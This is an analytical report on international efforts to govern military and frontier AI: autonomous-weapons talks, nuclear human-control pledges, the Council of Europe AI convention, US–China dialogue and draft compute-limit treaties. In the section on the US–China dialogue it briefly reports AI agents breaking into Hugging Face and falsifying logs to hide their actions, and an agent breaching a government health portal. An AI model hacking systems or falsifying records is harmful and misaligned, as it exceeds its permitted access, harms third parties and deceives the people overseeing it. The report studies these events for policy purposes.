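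The Hague call to action did little more than recognise the risks and invite further discussion. The Seoul blueprint went into more detail on risk assessment, human involvement and keeping AI from helping terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction. China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the blueprint. The 20 principles at A Coruña included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine endorsed them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but feared accepting tighter restrictions than their adversaries.

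Even at the peak, fewer than a third of the world's states endorsed these texts, so the lack of penalties was not enough to make most governments join. Attendance is part of the reason, since the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to The Hague. Some supporters of a treaty also regard voluntary declarations as a substitute for one, so a text that demands little of an army can be unwelcome to them. Brazil and Mexico have pressed for binding rules but have not endorsed the American declaration.

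### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. They did not sign a treaty or arrange any monitoring, and neither could easily have checked the software in the other's command system.

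Agreement between the two countries on any limit to military AI was still unusual. They probably agreed because each had reason to keep this rule whatever the other did. A president gains little by giving software the power to start a nuclear war, and may lose everything if it misreads a radar signal. The choice resembles the one in an AI race where both states greatly fear catastrophe. Monitoring matters less in such a case, because neither side has much to gain by cheating.

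Not every state has that incentive. A government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders may want retaliation to go ahead without them, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to automate part of that process. But American and Chinese leaders are probably confident enough that their forces would survive a first strike to wait for a human decision.

The two presidents also gave up very little. The United States, Britain and France had already said in 2022 that they would maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their governments can keep that promise while using AI to analyse satellite images, warn of an attack or advise a commander. Those uses carry some of the same danger, because a person with a few minutes to act on a false warning may approve a launch the software has in effect recommended.

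In Mexico's broader resolution of December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed states that did not vote against it. The earlier vote in the First Committee was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

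Britain, France and the United States thus voted against a demand that resembles their own stated policy. They may have worried about its wider scope, or refused to let the Assembly dictate how they run their nuclear forces. The text also described human control as a step to take "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", an aim they have resisted in other forums. The vote alone does not show which of these motives mattered, but it suggests that nuclear-armed states are more willing to affirm human control in their own words.

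Governments have more reason to want autonomous drones than to let machines make nuclear decisions. An autonomous drone can keep attacking when an enemy jams the radio link to its pilot, and one soldier can launch many at once. If a drone makes a mistake, people may die, but the army that launched it will usually survive. A government can therefore want to keep machines out of nuclear decisions and still want autonomous weapons, especially if it expects its rival to have them.

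### The review conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. On 5 September 2026 they agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do next.

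The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start treaty negotiations. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* describes proposals from the chair and three European governments. The table compares these proposals with the American plan and the final text.

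| Proposal | What governments would do | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Open negotiations on limits | Binding |
| Chair of the conference | Negotiate a protocol within two years | Binding |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate an instrument | Left open |
| United States | Continue expert talks for five years | Non-binding |
| Text agreed on 21 November | "Elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 | Left open |

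Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day by demanding that observers, including the European Union (EU), speak last. IBTimes UK reports that no other state backed the demand. Russia expected the EU to use its speaking time to denounce the war in Ukraine. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains in Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that delegates met informally all week and never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. As a result, they did not review how well members were applying the convention's existing rules.

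After talks through the final night, the parties told their expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. Rauf adds that Russia insisted on removing a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". This is a personal account, but it fits the published result. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, Anews reports.

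The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the agreement a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Because the decision required consensus, each side could block the other's plan. Supporters of a treaty did not get the verb or the legal form they wanted. The United States did not get everything it wanted either, because the mandate lasts two years instead of five and does not rule out a treaty.

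That veto helps opponents of a treaty more than supporters. If the experts agree on nothing by 2028, there will be no new limits, and governments that want to build autonomous weapons can continue as before. A government that opposes a treaty can therefore accept any number of further talks.

### The opponents' reasons

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. It forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, or that harm civilians out of proportion to the expected military gain, whatever weapon an army uses. In a paper of 4 November, the United States contends that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively harmful, so new prohibitions are unnecessary (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

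The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argues that existing law does not adequately address weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict. A commander can judge whether an attack is lawful only by knowing roughly what the weapon will hit and when. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the rest.

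Members of the convention have banned a specific new weapon before, rather than leaving it to general law. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind people, although general rules on unnecessary suffering already existed. The United States later accepted that ban. But governments had less to lose from it, because few armies depended on blinding lasers.

American officials also argue that autonomy can protect civilians. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* collects examples from military practice, and the November paper claims that weapons with well-used autonomous functions pose less risk to civilians than weapons without them. This may be true of a single strike if the machine aims better than a tired soldier, but it is less clear that it holds for a whole war. In the 2024 resolution, the Assembly warned that such weapons might lower the threshold for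 conflict and spread to armed groups, which better aim would not prevent.

The United States also argues that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty. This argument has some force for a technology that changes every few months, because a binding protocol would take additional time to ratify and could be slow to amend. But it is a weaker justification for the American request for five years to write the non-binding text, which was the longest timetable proposed. The conference chair had proposed two years for a binding protocol.

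The United States also objects that a treaty would bind some countries and not others. This is true of nearly every treaty, including the convention's existing protocols. The objection makes more sense as a fear that restraint would not be mutual. Breaking Defense summarises the American position in 2023 as a concern that a treaty would hamper useful technology in the countries that comply.

Definitions cause trouble as well. In a submission to the UN, the United States acknowledges that governments disagree about which weapons they are discussing, and that this has led them to different views of the right outcome. How much a ban would restrict China, for example, depends on the definition. China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute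 of International Relations describes this position as calculated ambiguity. In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning only weapons that combine several extreme features, including that nobody can stop them once they start. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept that ban and keep almost everything it is likely to build.

None of these objections concerns inspectors. The talks have stalled because the leading powers do not yet want a deal. Weisiger considers the same reluctance the main difficulty in nuclear arms control. The verification problem that Vaynman and Volpe foresee for military AI would become an obstacle later, if governments began to draft serious limits.

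### Whether supporters give up little

Support shrinks as governments come closer to a binding commitment. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution urging negotiations on rules. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that favour a legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that only 76 had said by September that they were ready to move to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, or 55 percent of its members. Campaigners compiled the counts of 130 and 76, and some governments may be willing without having said so. Still, the decline fits the idea that many states vote for resolutions in New York more to show approval than because they plan to accept limits.

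Most of the states in favour also have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up, while the main opponents have them or hope to. The week before the conference, North Korea boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo system (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). The nuclear ban divides states in the same way. But military advantage does not explain every vote. Belarus and Burundi are not leading developers, and Belarus may have followed its ally Russia.

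Having little to lose does not guarantee support either. About 185 states have no nuclear weapons, so a demand for human control over these weapons would not restrict their own forces. Yet only 118 states voted for it in December 2025, compared with 164 for the resolution on autonomous weapons at the same meeting. Many of the 44 abstainers probably rely on an American nuclear guarantee and did not want to strain relations with the United States by voting against its wishes.

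Britain, France and Germany all have large arms industries, but they were willing to negotiate an instrument as long as the question of whether it would be legally binding stayed open. They could have proposed nothing and relied on the American and Russian vetoes. Their plan let them join the majority in calling for rules while keeping the option of refusing a treaty later, so it is consistent with both real concern and a wish to avoid isolation.

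Some states in the majority probably voted out of sincere belief. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that, after the first committee vote in 2023, Egypt's representative said an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill. Regional groups also matter. In early September 2026, Brazil called for binding rules on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria did the same for the African states. Such joint appeals are consistent with acculturation, though shared interests could also produce them.

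Supporters could test their own commitment by negotiating a treaty outside the consensus forum, as governments did with the landmine convention. Rauf thinks the keenest supporters are increasingly prepared to do this if the 2027 and 2028 talks fail. No military power could then block the text, but the United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and the treaty would at first bind mainly states that have few of the weapons. Joining would be a harder decision for the countries on Russia's border. Four of the six that abstained in 2024 have since left the landmine convention, and a treaty that banned the use of autonomous weapons against soldiers would require them to give up another means of defence against Russia.

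## The record on frontier AI and the draft treaties

The first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Like a human rights treaty, the AI treaty consists mainly of non-reciprocal commitments, whereas a limit on frontier AI between the United States and China would depend on mutual restraint. So far those two governments have agreed only to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents.

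### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Parties to the AI convention must ensure that AI systems do not undermine human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They have to assess risks, give people a way to complain about serious violations, and usually make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Each party must also consider banning uses it judges incompatible with human rights. The text is general, so governments have a lot of freedom in how they meet these duties.

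The exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI:

- National defence is outside the convention.
- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as these respect international law and democratic institutions.
- Systems still in research and development are exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
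- For companies that are not acting for a public authority, a party can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks.

Early drafts covered both public and private bodies. In July 2023 the negotiators dropped that rule, along with specific rights such as human review of a machine's decision. Critics have blamed the United States, which took part as a non-member, but governments' negotiating positions remain secret.

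The convention has a research exemption, so a company that lost control of an unreleased system might break no rule that its government had accepted under the treaty. But the exemption might not protect a test that affected outsiders, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

### Many signatures and one ratification

The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. In September 2026 the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported that only the EU had deposited the document that completes ratification. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the convention still needed ratification by three member states and one other party. Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States had signed but not ratified.

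According to Portfolio, the EU could go first because its AI Act, a detailed law for companies and public bodies, already does most of what the convention requires. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that governments prefer treaties they can easily keep.

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose work Portfolio describes, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is hard law because it is a treaty that binds those who ratify it, and expressive because governments have so far used it mainly to show what they stand for. A government that signs can say it supports the first binding AI treaty without having to rewrite its laws.

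Portfolio gives two reasons for the delay. One is procedure, because ministries have to check existing laws and parliaments may have to vote. The other is reluctance. Once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will interpret the text and monitor how governments carry it out. The conference cannot punish anyone, but it could gradually narrow a government's choices while competitors accept no similar limits.

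Only the second reason supports Jimoh's reading, and it is too early to tell which reason applies. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention also needed five ratifications, and took about two years and four months to get them. After two years it had three, while the AI convention had one. If the AI convention still has fewer than five in 2028, procedure will be a poor explanation for the delay.

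The American signature is easier to interpret. President Biden's government signed four months before it left office, and signing did not require the Senate's approval. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A signature alone could not lock in Biden's policy, because his successor can decline to ratify.

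### Who signed the summit declarations

Governments have also met at a series of AI summits, each of which produced a text without legal force.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 | Yes | Yes |

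The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi text, which made no concrete demands on governments.

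The Paris declaration would have imposed no duty on the United States, so refusing to sign it was as expressive as signing. By refusing, the new administration signalled to American companies and foreign governments that it disliked AI regulation. The jump to 86 endorsements in New Delhi is weak evidence of growing support for limits, since the New Delhi text contained none.

### The US–China dialogue

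American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were badly matched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The United States sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. The talks did not continue after the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

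Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents involving frontier systems multiplied.

The best-known incidents came that summer. The American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, says nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Hugging Face attack took place in July, too late to explain the leaders' decision in May to talk, but it may help explain why they added an incident channel in September.

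The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an article in which the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the break-in was not a deliberate attack.

After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry described both in nearly the same words but called the technology AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording",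 Mint reports.

Neither government promised to limit anything, and they left "incident" undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody knew which events would qualify or what each side would have to report. By contrast, a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

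Experts who spoke to VOA differed on which events would prompt a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected notices when an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. Otherwise, US officials might not learn of an accident at an American company before Chinese officials did.

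A warning channel needs less trust than a limit on weapons. If an American company's agents accidentally damage a Chinese power grid, Washington has good reason to call before Beijing retaliates, even if it expects nothing in return. But it has less reason to call if nobody has noticed the intrusion. A full explanation might also reveal how capable the system was or how it got in, which is the transparency-security tradeoff on a small scale. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

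### What followed in November

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier named uncontrolled agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible subjects. One country's accident or carelessness in these areas could harm the other, so each gains if the other becomes more careful.

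Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This sounds wider than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments had put the Lima understanding in writing, whereas VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement of the new one. Bessent's account also does not specify what counts as a major operation or how much a person must do to be "involved".

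China's account of the Shenzhen meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he also repeated his claim that "whoever wins SI wins" and said he would keep restrictions on advanced chips. He evidently saw no contradiction between sharing safeguards and trying to win, but a treaty that limited training would force him to choose between them.

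The leaders' meeting was separate from the second round of the AI dialogue. According to China's commerce ministry, officials had held the first session during trade talks between 20 and 23 September and planned the next by the end of November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, dates the second session to 27 November. The two countries were also still establishing the incident channel in mid-November, according to Bessent's remarks in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

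### Whether trade paid for the AI talks

The September summit also produced a plan to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. China expected to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. Beijing listed the tariff cuts and the AI dialogue in one eight-point consensus. Its commerce ministry called the AI agreement one of the results of the economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both sides put their chief trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, in charge of it.

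The AI talks therefore should not be presented as an agreement that governments reached with no trade concessions under discussion. It is harder to show that they agreed to the talks in exchange for such concessions. Neither government has said that the tariff cuts depended on the AI dialogue, and a promise to exchange views commits them to so little that they would hardly need a reward for making it.

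Later events also suggest that the AI talks and the tariff deal can proceed separately. The tariff deal was still unfinished in mid-November, yet officials went on preparing the second AI session. If China had agreed to the talks in exchange for lower tariffs, it could have delayed them until the United States cut tariffs. On 16 November the United States made it harder for Chinese firms to use advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures but did not publicly cancel the dialogue.

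Trade may have helped indirectly. The two governments had extended their tariff truce until 10 January 2027, and both wanted to show that relations were improving. Talks on AI risks are a convenient way to do that. The AI talks also benefit from a negotiating team that already meets regularly, although this makes them vulnerable if the trade talks collapse. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably fallen after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

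This case alone does not show how much of the package's value comes from the AI talks. If the incident channel stayed open after the truce ended, that would suggest that each government values the warnings themselves.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Chan told AFP that "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Researchers have nevertheless drafted such treaties. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Scher's team accepts that the political will does not yet exist.

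In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party had just won control of both chambers, but a treaty would also need a president willing to negotiate it and the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop training of more powerful systems until developers could proceed safely, though people could keep using today's safe applications. Under the draft, training runs that use a total of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need monitoring. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

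These limits are far below the amount of computation used to train frontier models. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the proposed maximum, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A company could keep selling its existing models but could not train larger ones to replace them.

The limit on chips is easier to understand when compared with the time a cheater would need. The table uses an assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100, about 40 percent of its rated speed.

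| H100 chips working together | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Inspectors could safely miss one cluster of 16 chips, because it would need five years to reach the illegal level, but they would have to find a thousand chips in a warehouse. A cheat might also link many small clusters over the internet. Training would be slower that way, but the owner of each site could claim to be under the limit.

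A fixed limit also weakens as methods improve. A 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using no more than 10²⁴ operations could in three years match a system that would take about 23 times as many today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes training harder to detect.

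That ban would be much harder to police than the limit on computing. A few people can develop a better training method on a small number of chips, and the result may be a short piece of code. Governments would also have to forbid mathematicians and computer scientists from studying certain topics.

In return, a member would get protection from a system that somebody else might build. A government that doubts the danger would see only the lost medicines, weapons and economic growth that better systems might have brought. Raising the limits would reduce this loss but bring members closer to the danger they had joined to avoid.

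### How members could check one another

Computing limits appeal to treaty designers because large-scale training needs physical equipment. Researchers have proposed many ways to monitor it, each with a different weakness.

| Method | What it can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting chip factories and tracing sales | How many chips exist and who received them | Chips sold before the agreement, or smuggled since, may be missing from the records |
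| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | They do not show what the chips are doing |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Whether declared chips are still in place | Visitors may learn about other work at the site |
| Monitoring devices in or beside the chips | How much computing took place, and perhaps what kind | An owner may tamper with the device, or fear that it is a means of spying |
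| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the developer described the run honestly | Somebody has to handle the model and its data |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Some states may imprison anyone who talks |

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains how several of these methods could work together. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training run and give it to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of the run to check that the results matched the saved snapshots. Monitoring chip sales would make it harder to do forbidden training on undeclared chips.

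Inspectors could examine a random sample of the chips at a site instead of every chip. If 1 percent of the chips had done undeclared work, and each inspection reliably revealed it, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, whether the site has 30,000 chips or a million. But sampling is useless for a site that inspectors do not know about, so counting the chips matters more than inspecting any one of them.

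That count would be easiest for new chips, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Older chips are a bigger problem. If a country had bought a million chips and could account for 99 percent of them, the other 10,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Some of the missing chips would have broken or been scrapped, and an honest government might be unable to prove it. Iraq had the same difficulty with weapons it said it had destroyed.

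Secrets are harder to protect when the monitored computers do more than one job. The data centre that trains a chatbot may also hold a bank's records or analyse images for an army. A threshold of 16 chips would cover many military computers, and exempting them would give a government an obvious place to cheat. Designers hope to protect secrets by using sealed machines that both sides have checked. These would repeat the calculations and report only whether the rules were kept. Each side would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the machines.

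In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues found that states could eventually verify compliance through six largely independent approaches, two of which rely on separate monitoring devices and three on people. If one approach failed, another might still detect a violation. They warned, however, that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology. Under a treaty signed soon, governments would have to rely mainly on inspectors and intelligence, the methods most likely to raise fears of spying.

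Limits on computing could make AI resemble nuclear technology more than Vaynman and Volpe expected, but the resemblance would fade as armies and businesses moved more of their ordinary work onto the same chips.

### Chips as a reason to join

Scher and colleagues propose that members restrict exports of AI chips to countries outside the agreement, partly to stop an outsider from building the system that members had agreed not to build. The restriction would also give other countries a reason to join, much like the trade penalties in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without the restriction, a country could free-ride and attract the AI companies that members had restrained.

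This rule gives a safety agreement a commercial benefit. A country that imports its chips might join to keep its data centres running even if it cared little about superintelligence. But its government might do as little as possible to enforce the other rules.

The threat should work best on countries that have growing AI industries but cannot make advanced chips. It would be much weaker against China, because the United States already denies China its best chips without any treaty. Beijing would gain from joining only if membership brought better access. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. He has acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if America refuses to supply them. Bessent says China is buying few of the older H200 chips it is already allowed to import, and believes China is probably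 many years behind in making its own.

Existing export controls also complicate any rule that members must deny chips to outsiders. The US government justifies its controls partly by the need to stay ahead of China, and Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold their country back, so the new rule could look like the same policy. The two governments would have to show that a country could regain access to chips by accepting the limits, whichever side it took in their rivalry.

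Outsiders might also respond by building their own supply chain. That would take years, because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The penalty would be strong while outsiders remained dependent, but if they succeeded, members would lose both the penalty and their best way of counting the world's chips.

### How easily a member could leave

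A government is more likely to join an uncertain agreement if it can withdraw later. But the same right would let its rival withdraw, and the government has to consider what would happen then.

Suppose a treaty is worth 3 to a state while both sides want to stay in. If the treaty doesn't allow exit, a state that wants to leave gets −8. If it allows immediate exit, a state that leaves gets 0, but a state whose rival leaves gets −8. If it requires a year's notice, with the chips under seal during that year, a state gets −2 whichever side leaves. One government is confident of its own policy but suspicious of its rival, and sees a 5 percent chance that it will want to leave and a 30 percent chance that its rival will. The other government is unsure of itself, and puts its own chance at 30 percent and its rival's at 5 percent. For simplicity, the two never want to leave at the same time.

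| Exit rule | Value to the suspicious state | Value to the unsure state |
|---|---|---|
| No exit | 2.45 | −0.30 |
| Exit at once | −0.45 | 1.55 |
| A year's notice, chips under seal | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The unsure state would reject a treaty without an exit, and the suspicious one would reject a treaty that its rival could leave overnight. Both would accept a treaty that allows withdrawal with notice. With other numbers they might agree on different terms, but a rule that makes joining more attractive to one government can make it less attractive to another.

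A party can leave the Council of Europe's convention about three months after giving notice. The length of notice matters less there because one party's departure does not make the others less safe. The same notice period could be dangerous in a superintelligence treaty. A state with 100,000 H100 chips could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations within seven hours of leaving. In about five months, it could finish a training run 500 times that limit, comparable to the largest known runs of 2025.

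A year's notice helps only if the departing state obeys the rules during that year. A government that has decided to race may not respect a notice period, and Ukraine's suspension of the landmine convention shows that states sometimes ignore exit rules when they feel threatened. Drafters could require a departing state to disable its largest data centres before it leaves. That would protect everyone else, but the government would lose much of what it hoped to gain by leaving. A state unsure about the danger would see such a rule as allowing almost no exit, and might not join.
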